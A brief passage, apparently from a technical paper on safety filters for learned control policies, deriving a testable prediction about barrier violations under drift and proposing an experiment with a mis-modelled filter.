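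The input-to-state bound gives a testable prediction that if a policy always pushes against the barrier, its violations should deepen by 1/α metres for each metre per second of drift. A policy that corrects its position to keep its own margin should start violating the barrier only when the drift has used up that margin. Training a second set of policies with a filter that has the wrong model, then running them with the corrected filter, would measure how much of the original filter's excess caution or permissiveness remains in the policies.
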